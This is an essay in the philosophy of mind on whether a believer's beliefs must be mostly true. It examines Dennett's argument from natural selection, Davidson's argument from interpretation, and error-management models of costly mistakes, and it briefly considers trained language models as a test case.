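# Must a believer's beliefs be mostly true? The arguments from natural selection and from charity, and how they apply to trained AI systems

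## What it means to say that beliefs are mostly true

In two well-known arguments in the philosophy of mind, the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson concluded that a creature with beliefs could not be wrong about nearly everything. Dennett argued from evolution in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a capacity for belief that produced mostly falsehoods would have been useless to any animal, and would not count as a capacity for belief at all. Davidson argued from interpretation, the work of making out what a stranger thinks and means, that anyone who can be understood in this way must be right about most things. Both arguments now bear on language models, computer systems that learn from large amounts of text. To judge either argument, one has to know what counts as a belief, in what sense beliefs "must" be mostly true, and what "mostly" measures.

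### Belief in a thin sense

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, with or without reflection, so an adult's beliefs include that they have a head. Philosophers use the word without the doubt that "I believe so" signals in ordinary English, or the suggestion of religion or politics in talk of a person's beliefs. Here, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action or inference accordingly. It need not be conscious, and the believer need not be able to put it into words. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) uses a similar definition and calls a belief that is false to some degree a misbelief.

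Dennett gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone watching knows which way the mouse will go, without having studied mazes or mouse brains. The watcher supposes that the mouse believes there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right, and that it wants to eat and to avoid danger. Going right is the sensible thing to do, so the watcher correctly predicts that the mouse will do it. Dennett called anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it an intentional system. He did not insist that the mouse "really" has beliefs. He wrote, in effect, that we could call them belief-analogues and still make the same predictions.

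If a wax copy replaces the cheese, the mouse still goes right, because what is there affects its path only through what the mouse represents and wants. Dennett accepted such cases, since people go on ascribing beliefs to a mouse after they have tricked it. Neither he nor Davidson held that every belief must be true.

The requirements for having beliefs are vaguer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the causal role of belief in three parts: what causes a belief (typically evidence), what actions it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. Some marine bacteria have states that play very little of this role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers them down towards mud and away from oxygen that would poison them. The philosopher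 Fred Dretske took the magnets to represent the direction of safe water, but he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they have no integrated set of representational states and do not learn by association. The mouse is a much better candidate because it combines information about the cat, the cheese and its own hunger.

### How natural selection reaches beliefs

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when animals with that trait leave more offspring because of it. No step in this process checks beliefs against the facts. A belief affects selection only through its effects on the animal's behavior and body. McKay and Dennett point out that beliefs can set off emotional and immune reactions as well as actions.

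A second mouse might run right because it wrongly believes the left-hand hole is blocked. On that evening it gets the cheese and escapes the cat, just as the well-informed mouse does. Over many evenings, though, the cat will sometimes wait on the right. The well-informed mouse then goes left, because its beliefs depend on where the cat is, while the second mouse still believes the left-hand hole is blocked and runs into the cat. The advantage comes from truth-tracking, which means having states that vary with the facts and would have been different had the facts been different.

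Single cases prove little either way. McKay and Dennett quote a story by the philosopher Stephen Stich about a man called Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had falsely believed that it left at 8:45, he would have lived. Stich himself thought such cases too unusual to show that true beliefs are generally a disadvantage, and McKay and Dennett add that selection acts on dependable regularities, not freak crashes. We should therefore assess the faculty that produces beliefs by its reliability, which is the share of true beliefs among those it produces in a stated range of circumstances. The range must be stated because a process can be reliable in some circumstances and unreliable in others. Magnetic north slopes downward in the northern hemisphere and upward in the southern, so the magnets that guide northern bacteria away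 from oxygen would carry them towards it if someone moved them south.

Biologists and philosophers agree on this mechanism but disagree about how many of the resulting beliefs are true. McKay and Dennett conclude that what helps survival and what is true go together, with a few exceptions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) reply that evolution favours accurate beliefs only to the extent that accuracy raises fitness, and that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on misbeliefs.

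### Three claims that sound alike

"Beliefs must be mostly true" can express any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The biological claim is that natural selection makes belief-forming faculties reliable. This is a causal claim about history, which researchers can test with models of evolution and observations of animals. It might hold for one species but not another, or for beliefs about food but not beliefs about the afterlife. If the claim is right, an animal with mostly false beliefs would be unlikely to survive, but the idea of such an animal would not be contradictory.

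The interpretive claim, which is Davidson's, is that an interpreter can only ascribe beliefs that are mostly true. It does not depend on ancestry. In a passage of "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" reproduced in the blog post *Davidson and coherence* (2012), he held that correctly understanding what a person says, believes and wants leads to the conclusion that most of the person's beliefs are true.

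The constitutive claim is stronger than either, since it says that nothing could have beliefs if most of them were false. It concerns what a belief is, and it allows no exceptions, however odd the creature's history and whether or not anyone tries to interpret it. Dennett moved from survival value to this claim within a few sentences, but he marked the difference by writing that a soluble fish is an evolutionary impossibility, while a system for false beliefs cannot even be described coherently.

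Unusual cases show how the three claims differ. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a mouse out of mud. The biological claim doesn't apply to this mouse, because it has no ancestors, but the other two apply as they do to any mouse. Or suppose a creature's inner states are mostly false, but its errors cancel out so that every observer takes it for a sensible animal with true beliefs. This case is compatible with the interpretive claim, because nobody ascribes the false beliefs to the creature. But it contradicts the constitutive claim, so a defender of that claim has to reply that the description of the creature makes no sense.

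Whether we can infer one claim from another depends on what beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "interpretationism" for the view, which it attributes to both Dennett and Davidson, that having beliefs is just behaving in a way an observer can make sense of by ascribing beliefs. An interpretationist who accepts the interpretive claim has therefore more or less accepted the constitutive one. Someone who thinks beliefs are representations stored in the head can accept the first without the second, because a stored representation could exist and be false regardless of how observers interpret it. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on the evolutionary or learning history that produced it. If they are right, biology helps determine what a belief is about, which also brings the biological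 claim closer to the constitutive one.

This last route has a gap, though, because a thing can have a function that it seldom performs. Even if the function of a belief is to be true, it does not follow that most beliefs are true. McKay and Dennett repeat Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although hardly any of them do. Similarly, people often say that a false belief is defective, but we cannot infer how many beliefs are true from a standard that they ought to meet.

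### What "mostly" measures

Dennett's condition on belief is that "in general, normally, more often than not", if a subject believes something, it is true. The three phrases differ in meaning. "Normally" can describe how a thing works when it works properly, however rarely that happens, as with sperm, few of which ever fertilize an egg. "More often than not" means that more than half of the subject's beliefs are true, which requires a total number of beliefs to measure against.

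The obvious way to find what share of a subject's beliefs are true is to divide the number of true beliefs by the total, but the total is hard to find. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that we cannot store every belief separately. The same example makes it hard to count truths. A person who wrongly thinks that there are seven planets is committed to there being fewer than eight, which is false, but also to there being fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, which are all true. This one error therefore brings infinitely many truths with it, but also infinitely many falsehoods, such as that there are seven planets and two is even, that there are seven planets and four is even, and so on. The share of truths then depends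 on the order in which we list them all. It is half if truths and falsehoods alternate, and it settles at 90 per cent if we list nine truths for every falsehood, even though the person's beliefs are the same.

One might count only the beliefs that a mind actually stores. Their number is finite, since, as McKay and Dennett remark, no finite brain could store a separate belief about each prime number. But the count depends on how the mind stores them. If it stores something like sentences, one can in principle count them. If it stores something like a map, moving one mountain on the map changes its distance from every village, and it is unclear whether the map holds one belief or thousands. For an interpretationist, there may be no stored items to count. Dennett noted that one can predict a mouse equally well by giving it many beliefs in truths of logic and few rules of inference, or many rules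 and few such beliefs. Beliefs in truths of logic are all true, so an observer who chooses the first description raises the proportion of the mouse's beliefs that are true without learning anything about the mouse.

Even with a fixed list of someone's beliefs, there is more than one way to measure whether they are mostly true. Suppose a woman who lives by foraging has exactly 100 beliefs. Sixty are about the stars and thirty are about her ancestors. All ninety are true, but none of her practical decisions depends on them. The other ten are about which mushrooms are safe and where the clean water is. She acts on these every day, and all ten are false. Her beliefs are therefore mostly true if we count each belief once, but we could also count each time she uses one. If each of the ninety comes up once a month, in conversation, and each practical belief comes up thirty times, only 90 of her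 390 uses are of true beliefs. Her brother's ten practical beliefs are true and his other ninety are false, so by the same reckoning his beliefs are mostly false by number and mostly true by use.

| Measure | The forager | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| By count | 90% true | 10% true |
| By use, conversation included | 23% | 77% |
| By use in practical decisions | 0% | 100% |
| By subject: stars | 100% | 0% |
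| By subject: ancestors | 100% | 0% |
| By subject: food and water | 0% | 100% |

By count, the forager is the better informed of the two, but she will die first. Averaging across the three subjects would not settle the matter, because the result depends on how we divide them. Her average is 67 per cent with the subjects in the table, but 50 per cent if we combine stars and ancestors into one subject, "distant things".

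The biological claim fits the measure by use. Selection acts directly on the ten practical beliefs and hardly at all on the ninety idle ones. It may still affect the idle ones indirectly, since the forager forms both kinds with the same eyes and habits of inference, but how far reliability about mushrooms carries over to stars is a separate empirical question. Use is also a rough measure, because one mistake about a mushroom can do more harm than a hundred about the weather. Davidson's claim fits the measure by subject. He held that a person can be wrong about a thing only if they have many true beliefs about it, so he would have doubted the example. To be wrong about where the clean water is, the forager must know a good deal about water, and a list of exactly 100 beliefs leaves that knowledge out.

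"Mostly true" can also mean that each belief is nearly right. McKay and Dennett imagine a computer that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. It gives the correct answer for an apple falling from a tree but a wrong one for an apple moving near the speed of light. Newton's laws are strictly false, so a strict count of true beliefs would exclude every belief in them, even though the error is too small to matter to anyone who deals only with objects at everyday speeds.

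### Why trained systems are a test case

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its makers train it in two phases. In pretraining, a procedure compares the model's probabilities with the piece that actually came next, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, makes those changes, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, people or other programs score the results on whether they are preferred, correct or successful, and further changes to the weights make high-scoring outputs more likely.

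Training scores a model's output, so, like natural selection, it affects internal states only through their effect on that output. But natural selection depends on survival, since a mouse that misjudges the cat leaves no descendants. A model that predicts badly has its weights changed and continues training, and the next adjustment doesn't depend on its survival. Developers do abandon poor models and copy good ones, which is a kind of selection among whole models, but most of the shaping happens within a single model.

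A trained system can therefore help show which steps of an argument depend on survival. This is hard to tell with a mouse, because survival and accurate perception have always been linked in its evolution. Survival plays no part in a language model, so if the model's internal states are reliable on some subject, the explanation has to come from prediction, reward, or the text itself, and the biological claim cannot simply carry over. The interpretive and constitutive claims include no condition about origins. Dennett listed origin, consciousness and material among the things that make no difference to whether one can treat something as an intentional system, and his first example of such a system was a chess-playing computer.

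## Dennett's argument from natural selection

Two years before *Intentional Systems* appeared, the American philosopher W. V. Quine discussed induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble old ones, in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He wrote that every reasonable expectation depends on a resemblance between circumstances. But things resemble one another in countless ways. A bird that falls ill after eating a red berry on a hillside could start avoiding either red berries or hillsides. If it avoids hillsides, it will soon eat another red berry in the valley. Quine counted a sense of similarity among our animal endowments, and he thought natural selection had presumably produced it, insofar as it gives us reasonable success in simple inductions (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals whose inductions habitually fail, he wrote, show a "pathetic but praiseworthy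 tendency" to die before they can breed (quoted in Quotewise).

Quine's version of the biological claim is cautious. He described a tendency and habits of expectation, but did not say how many of a creature's beliefs are true. He also held that people move away from their innate sense of similarity as they mature and science gives them other standards. An animal could therefore be good at avoiding red berries and wrong about most of physics. Dennett wanted a conclusion about belief in general.

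### The argument step by step

Dennett imagined landing on a distant planet and finding things that move about, multiply and decay, but are otherwise quite unlike us. If natural selection has been at work there, he argued, these creatures will respond to at least some common events in ways that normally help them reproduce. An observer can work out what endangers and what sustains them, then which goals would serve their needs and which information would be useful, and can ascribe beliefs and desires accordingly. Later in the paper he turned to creatures that can speak, and there he drew his conclusion about truth. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

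1. Natural selection gives creatures a roughly optimal design, so they normally respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce.
2. Ascribing beliefs to a creature has a point only if the beliefs generally suit its environment and the creature acts suitably on them.
3. Beliefs that generally suit the environment are generally true.
4. So a capacity to believe has survival value only if it is a capacity to believe truths.
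5. A mechanism that produced mostly falsehoods would fail the condition in step 2, and so would not be a capacity to believe at all.

Dennett stated every step except the third. He required ascribed beliefs to be "appropriate to the environment", and in the next sentence he wrote about truths, as though appropriate beliefs and true beliefs were the same.

The second step depends on the purpose of ascribing beliefs, which is to predict behaviour. A man standing under a tree suggests that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and suggests that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett avoided this circularity by assuming that people in general have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Without an assumption like this, we could make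 any belief fit any behaviour by adding a strange enough desire, so we could predict nothing.

Dennett called the fourth step an "eccentric" way of putting his point, because it misleadingly suggests that a species first evolves a faculty for mostly false beliefs and then loses it because it is useless. He accepted that mutation produces useless mechanisms, but argued that their defects prevent them from being belief systems. He concluded that a false belief system is "a conceptual impossibility".

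The soluble fish, which Dennett borrowed from a short story by MacDonald Harris, shows how a creature with mostly false beliefs differs from an ordinary biological impossibility. We know what a soluble fish would be, so we can explain that there are none because they would dissolve. A rabbit with mostly false beliefs is harder to describe. If a rabbit eats beside foxes and bolts from empty fields, we might well say that it is wrong about foxes, provided it finds grass, its burrow and other rabbits as if it knew where they were. If it failed at those things too, chewing stones and running into trees, we would stop talking about its beliefs and suspect brain damage. On Dennett's view, there would be nothing left to describe as false belief. The example doesn't cover a rabbit whose errors happen to make it behave sensibly, and Dennett excluded that case only by assuming that creatures want what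 is good for them.

### Two conditions on belief and avowal

Dennett drew from this two conditions for applying the concept of belief. The first is that x's beliefs are normally true. The second is that x normally believes what it avows, where to avow something is to state that one believes it. If either condition failed, he thought, there would be no believers who could tell us their beliefs.

Dennett's case for the second condition also starts from evolution. He argued that capacities evolve together. Sharp eyes are no use to an animal that cannot move, and a predator's skills are no use to one that cannot digest meat. Likewise, language needs something to transmit, and a capacity for false communication would be only "an emission proclivity of no systematic value to the species". By transmitting true beliefs he meant only changing other members of the species for the better. He did not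 discuss what a liar might gain at others' expense, which is the starting point of signalling theory.

Dennett added in brackets that, given the first condition, what x avows is also true. This follows only if we also assume that the beliefs people state are a fair sample of the beliefs they have. Suppose a man has 1,000 beliefs, 900 of them true, and in his whole life he states only fifty, always sincerely. If he talks only about astrology, all fifty may come from the 100 false ones. He would then satisfy both conditions even though everything he said was false.

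Dennett also meant the two conditions to explain why belief seems to involve an "ought". Telling people to believe only what is true does not help, because they already take their beliefs to be true and have no separate way to pick out the false ones. He therefore placed this "ought" in the conditions for ascribing beliefs at all. Someone who makes an assertion can be asked for evidence that it is true and for signs in their behaviour that they believe it, but such challenges have to be the exception.

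Sometimes the conditions conflict. When a man sincerely contradicts himself, we can take him at his word and credit him with irrational beliefs, or insist that he is rational and cannot mean what he says. Dennett thought that neither position was stable, and that brain science would not settle the matter. Even if we could predict from a man's neurons every sentence he would agree to, we might have found only what Dennett called "assent-inducers". Whether they were beliefs would depend on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were.

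One could try to avoid the difficulty by setting a limit on how much error a believer may commit. Dennett compared this to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game is legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. If a population of poor players made three unnoticed illegal moves per game on average, they would still be playing ordinary chess badly, rather than a different game in which *k* is three. To say otherwise would confuse the norm they follow with the violations they fail to notice. Similarly, people do believe contradictions, but no rule of belief permits this.

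The chess analogy is a good reason not to set a fixed limit on errors, but it gives less support to the claim that most beliefs are true. Illegal moves would still be illegal in a club where players made thirty of them a game, and if the players took back each one when somebody pointed it out, we might reasonably say they were still trying to play chess. Being subject to a norm seems to depend at least partly on accepting correction, which a creature could do while being wrong more often than right. Dennett's own treatment of animals supports this view. He was reluctant to say without scare quotes that a newly hatched duckling "believes" the first moving thing it sees is its mother, partly because the behaviour does not adapt.

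### What natural selection adds

If the conceptual claim is right, every possible believer has mostly true beliefs, including the mouse that lightning assembles in a swamp. Evolution then cannot be why beliefs are mostly true, just as marriage customs are not why bachelors are unmarried. Evolution can still explain how believers came to exist, and it gives an observer a reason to try ascribing beliefs to strange creatures before watching them for long, as it did on the distant planet.

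Selection leaves animals with inner states that guide them well enough, but it is still a biological question whether those states are mostly accurate. If a species' inner states were mostly inaccurate, the conceptual claim that a believer's beliefs must be mostly true would survive, but only because that species would not count as having beliefs. No discovery in zoology could refute the claim, and for the same reason we cannot use it to learn whether a given animal's inner states are accurate.

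The claim also depends on Dennett's interpretationism. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) explains this view with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally responds as Ruth does but computes her responses quite differently. For Dennett, all three have the same beliefs because the same ascriptions predict what they will do, and nothing inside them has to correspond to each belief. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are stored representations would want to look inside Sally before deciding what she believes, or how much of it is true.

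If we give up the conceptual claim and keep the biological one, it is hard to see why useful beliefs should be mostly true. The first step of the argument covers only suitable responses to "at least some of the more common event-types", which is much less than true beliefs about most things. Dennett sometimes claimed more for selection. He predicted that over 900 of 1,000 American mathematicians would answer "thirty-five" if asked for seven times five, and attributed this to an "evolution-guaranteed" fact about how well people are designed. But selection never acted on multiplication tables. Evolution may have given people the ability to learn arithmetic, but they learned the tables at school.

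Another difficulty is that selection depends on how well rivals do relative to one another, so a lineage can succeed even if most of its beliefs are false. Suppose that each morning one tree in ten has ripe fruit, and every bird flies first to the tree where it believes the fruit is. Guessing would succeed one time in ten. Birds that are right three times in ten will, other things being equal, displace birds that are right twice in ten, yet 70 per cent of their beliefs about where the fruit is are false. Dennett could answer that the bird believes only that this tree is the best one to try first, which may well be true every time. But this makes most of the bird's beliefs true by redescribing what it believes, and selection would have favoured the same birds under either description. Stich separately objected that some false beliefs are safer than true ones.

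### Design without ancestors

Dennett's paper begins with a chess-playing computer, which has no ancestors in the biological sense. He distinguished three ways of predicting its moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its parts. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that nothing breaks. The best machines of the time were already too complicated for a human opponent to predict in either way, so the opponent had to adopt the intentional stance, working out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information and expecting the machine to make it. When this works, it is because the machine functions as its makers designed it and the design is close to optimal. The machine's origin makes no difference, as with any intentional system.

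We can therefore replace the first step with the more general claim that something has given the system a roughly optimal design. On the distant planet, natural selection is the reason to think so. For the computer, Dennett credited the programmers. The remaining steps require good design but not evolution, so a creature or machine with some other history could also meet the condition.

Dennett defined rationality here as optimal design relative to a set of goals and constraints, which makes the argument more general but also limits what follows from it. A chess computer built to win needs accurate information about the position of the pieces, and perhaps about its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. It needs no information about the weather, and would play no worse if its memory contained falsehoods about it. Good design therefore gives us reason to expect truth only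 about what matters to the goal, and only as much truth as the goal requires. Dennett conceded that the machine's rationality was "pinched and artificial".

He also treated optimal design as a starting assumption that observers revise. We assume at first that a new opponent is highly rational, and lower our estimate when it blunders. If we find more and more flaws, predicting its behavior from beliefs and desires becomes so cumbersome that we go back to the design stance. The assumption is therefore justified for a given system only if it yields good predictions.

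### How Dennett restated the argument

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned the first condition into a rule that observers should ascribe to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The rule leaves out truths that nobody cares about, such as the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers at a party, which a guest could easily learn but normally doesn't. To ascribe a false belief, an observer has to explain how it arose, and the explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man in a bar who wrongly believes there is a snake on a stool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett doubted that anyone could agree on how to count beliefs, but he guessed that his rule would cover more than nine-tenths of the beliefs a person holds.

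Observers who follow a rule to ascribe truths will ascribe mostly truths. But the rule also leads to predictions that could fail. In Dennett's example, we hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss to dinner and tell him to pick up some wine. We predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The prediction depends on the husband's knowing where he lives, how to drive and which shops sell wine. If people were wrong about such things as often as they were right, predictions like this would usually fail. Their success is evidence, independent of any premise about evolution, that everyday beliefs are mostly true.

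The same test rules out some things we would not want to count as believers. Dennett remarked that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. If that were enough for belief, we could easily describe a system whose only belief is false. He excluded the lectern because ascribing beliefs and desires to it does not help us predict anything we could not already predict.

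The evidence from prediction is much weaker for theories. In a note to the paper, Dennett supposed for the sake of argument that the Greek philosopher Democritus had an entirely false physics. Democritus would still have been right about which house he lived in, what to look for in a pair of sandals, and millions of passing things he saw. Dennett answered the objection that a false theory distorts every observation its holder makes by arguing that if Democritus had forgotten his physics, his everyday expectations would hardly have changed. He also distinguished beliefs from opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of a particular sentence, and said that this distinction makes it nearly trivial that most beliefs are true. The distinction protects the first condition but weakens the bracketed addition to the second, because what people put into words will often be opinions.

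Evolution plays a smaller part in this version. Dennett said that the intentional stance works on a thermostat because engineers designed the thermostat well, and on people because evolution designed them to believe what they ought to believe. He thought the explanation for people was true but "strikingly uninformative", since it does not explain how the brain does this.

The word "ought" became central. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, another paper of this period, which Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that a system's beliefs are those it ought to have given its senses, its needs for knowledge and its life so far, and that they are therefore in general true and relevant to its life. Stich thought much of this was close to right, apart from what he called an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". Dennett (1981) replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, where he defended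 the assumption of rationality, including against Stich's example of a boy selling lemonade who gives the wrong change.

By 2009, McKay and Dennett were calling the claim that true beliefs are adaptive a "default presumption" and looking for exceptions to it. Evidence about particular kinds of belief can overturn such a presumption, but not the conceptual claim Dennett made in 1971.

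## When errors have unequal costs

Stich objects that some false beliefs are safer than true ones, because some mistakes do more harm than others. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) sets out this objection, and *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) criticises writers who think widespread irrationality is biologically or conceptually impossible. In Stich's example, an omnivore has to judge whether a kind of food is poisonous. If it mistakes a safe food for poison, it misses some meals, but the opposite mistake may kill it. An animal that concludes "poison" on slight evidence will often be wrong, yet it may leave more offspring than one that waits for proof.

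Dennett accepted a case of this kind in a 1987 footnote that McKay and Dennett quote. An animal needs to know which rivals it can beat in a fight. Dennett thought it would do better to believe that it would lose to some rivals it could beat, because it could then distinguish between rivals less finely and would be protected against its own bad days and a rival's lucky blows.

### Sick rats and harmless flavours

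The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues studied how rats learn what to avoid. In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966), Garcia and Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others electric shocks. Later they offered the flavour without the light and click, and the light and click without the flavour. The rats that had fallen ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite. Further experiments by Garcia's group showed that rats learned to avoid a flavour even if they fell ill more than half an hour after tasting it.

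In the X-ray condition the flavour was harmless, so if the rats came to believe that it had made them ill, their ordinary way of learning had led them to a false belief. Outside the laboratory, food causes nausea far more often than flashes of light do, so a rat that blames what it last tasted will usually be right to blame food. It will also avoid some safe foods because it happened to eat them before an infection made it ill. The experiments show that rats learn in a way that can produce such errors, but not how many of a wild rat's aversions are mistaken.

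Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, rejected the argument that evolved creatures must be rational because selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs. He argued that a strategy could be advantageous without our having it, and that selection need not favour only, or even primarily, reliable strategies. Stich had also criticised the argument, but Feldman thought some of those criticisms failed because they relied on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments.

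The experimenters measured drinking, so their results don't establish what the rats believed. A rat might stop drinking because it believes the flavour causes illness, or because the flavour now disgusts it. People can have this kind of aversion without a false belief. Someone who knows that flu made them sick, and not the prawns they had for dinner, may still be unable to eat prawns for years.

### How likely a danger has to be

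We can work out how much evidence of danger an animal should require before it acts. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle, and a proportion *p* of such rustles come from a fox. If the rabbit stays and there is a fox, it loses *M*, the cost of a missed danger. If it runs and there is no fox, it loses *F*, the cost of a false alarm. We count the other two outcomes, running from a real fox and staying when there is none, as zero. Running then costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and staying costs *pM*, so running is cheaper when

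(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, that is, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the rabbit should run only when a fox is more likely than not. If *M* is 99 and *F* is 1, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. When a rustle signals a fox 5 per cent of the time, the rabbit should then run even though 95 per cent of these alarms are false, because its average loss is 0.95 if it runs and 4.95 if it stays.

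When some errors do more harm than others, selection can favour an animal that makes more mistakes overall. Suppose two rabbits each spend 1,000 evenings in a field, and a fox comes on ten of those evenings.

| | Slow to take alarm | Quick to take alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes missed | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms | 5 | 150 |
| Total cost | 203 | 150 |
| Alarms that are correct | 62% | 6% |
| All judgements that are correct | 99.3% | 85% |

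The quick rabbit makes over twenty times as many mistakes and still does better, so Stich is right that selection can favour the less reliable of two processes. But the quick rabbit is right on 85 per cent of evenings, counting the many when it correctly judged that there was no fox. It would do even better if it detected every fox with fewer false alarms. McKay and Dennett make this point about smoke detectors. We prefer one that sometimes goes off for burnt toast to one that misses fires, but we would rather have one that made neither mistake.

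### A false belief or a cautious policy

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000, applies this reasoning to human judgement. It predicts that where one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors' reproductive success more than the other, people will tend to make the less harmful one. Haselton and Buss used it to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argued that a missed opportunity reduced a man's reproductive success more than a fruitless courtship did. For a woman, being abandoned with a child did more harm than a delay, and women do appear to underestimate how committed men are. Other apparent examples include overestimating how likely food is to be contaminated and judging that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does.

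Some of these biases may have a simpler explanation. In a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, the psychologist David Dunning discussed people's tendency to underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly trusts a stranger finds out, but someone who refuses to trust never learns whether the stranger would have been honest. When Dunning and a colleague told people about the honest strangers as well, their cynicism disappeared and they made more profitable decisions. We would expect this if they had been reasoning sensibly from one-sided evidence, whereas an inherited bias should be harder to correct.

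Even where the bias is real, it need not involve a false belief. The calculation above is about when the rabbit should run, and a rabbit could run while correctly believing that there is a small chance of a fox. McKay and Dennett compare this with people looking before they cross a road they are almost sure is empty. These people believe only that a car might be coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether there was a car, so that either mistake would be fatal, they might well bet that there was none.

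We cannot ask a rabbit to bet, but we can change the stakes. If a starving rabbit keeps feeding after the same rustle that makes a well-fed one run, this suggests that it tracks how likely a fox is separately from how bad a mistake would be. If it reacts the same way whatever the stakes, it may have only a single alarm state that functions as both a belief and a desire. It would then be harder to say whether the rabbit holds a false belief or follows a cautious policy.

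Separating the two helps because animals often use one belief in several decisions. Suppose a mother rabbit who hears the rustle must also decide whether to move her young to another burrow. Moving them costs 20 if there is no fox, and leaving them costs 99 if there is one, so she should move them only if the chance of a fox is above 17 per cent. If she correctly believes that the chance is 5 per cent, she runs but leaves her young where they are, at an average cost of 5.90. If she believes that a fox is there, she also moves them, which raises the average cost to 19.95. Even if she believed that there was no fox and did neither, the average cost would be lower, at 9.90.

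In *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001), the philosopher Christopher Stephens analysed creatures with separate beliefs and desires and concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad, but not universal, range of circumstances. The rabbit example suggests that exceptions are likely when a belief bears on a single decision, because the belief can be biased to suit that decision. Accuracy is more useful when a belief bears on many decisions and the consequences of error differ between them.

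Haselton and Buss accepted in their commentary that selection could produce cautious actions without false beliefs, but said this did not show that it had. Dogs cool themselves by panting, but that does not mean humans have no sweat glands. They also thought a false belief could do things that a policy could not. A man who wrongly believes that a woman is interested in him may be less afraid of rejection, and his confidence may sometimes win her over. They left the question of whether each bias lies in perception, belief or action to be settled by experiment.

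### What evidence would show a false belief

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, give formal conditions under which selection favours fewer errors. The animals must all form beliefs about the same propositions, they must do better by believing a truth than by disbelieving it, and the payoffs must be the same for all of them. Suppose a proposition is true with probability *p*, and an animal gains *b*₁ by correctly believing it and *b*₂ by correctly disbelieving it. If its error rates in the two cases are *e*₁ and *e*₂, accuracy brings it

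*pb*₁(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *p*)*b*₂(1 − *e*₂)

on average. Lowering either error rate raises this sum, however unequal the benefits. The inequality therefore favours extra errors only when an animal cannot reduce one kind without increasing the other, as when the quick rabbit avoids missing foxes by taking alarm at the wind.

The result changes if the animals form beliefs about different propositions. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that live among flies and airgun pellets. The cautious frog only ever believes "fly or pellet" or "neither", and is never wrong, but it eats everything in the first group. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes confuses them. It does better than the cautious frog when

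*cs*₂(1 − *e*₂) > *bs*₁*e*₁,

where *c* is the cost of eating a pellet, *b* the benefit of eating a fly, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are how often flies and pellets appear, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are how often the frog mistakes each for the other. In their numerical example, pellets appear five times as often as flies, a pellet costs 80 and a fly brings 2. The risky frog then wins with any error rate between a half and 200/201. If it is wrong nine times in ten about flies and pellets, and always right when there is neither, about two-thirds of its beliefs are false, and it still beats a frog that is never wrong.

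However, the example depends on Roche and Sober's assumption that the cautious frog eats whenever it believes "fly or pellet". They note that the condition would be different if it did not. If the cautious frog ate neither and the numbers stayed the same, the risky frog would do better only if it erred less than once in 201 times. Most of the risky frog's advantage in the original example came from eating fewer pellets, not from having false beliefs. Roche and Sober claim only that such strategies are possible, though they think the general pattern is common, since many animals live where harmful things outnumber nutritious ones.

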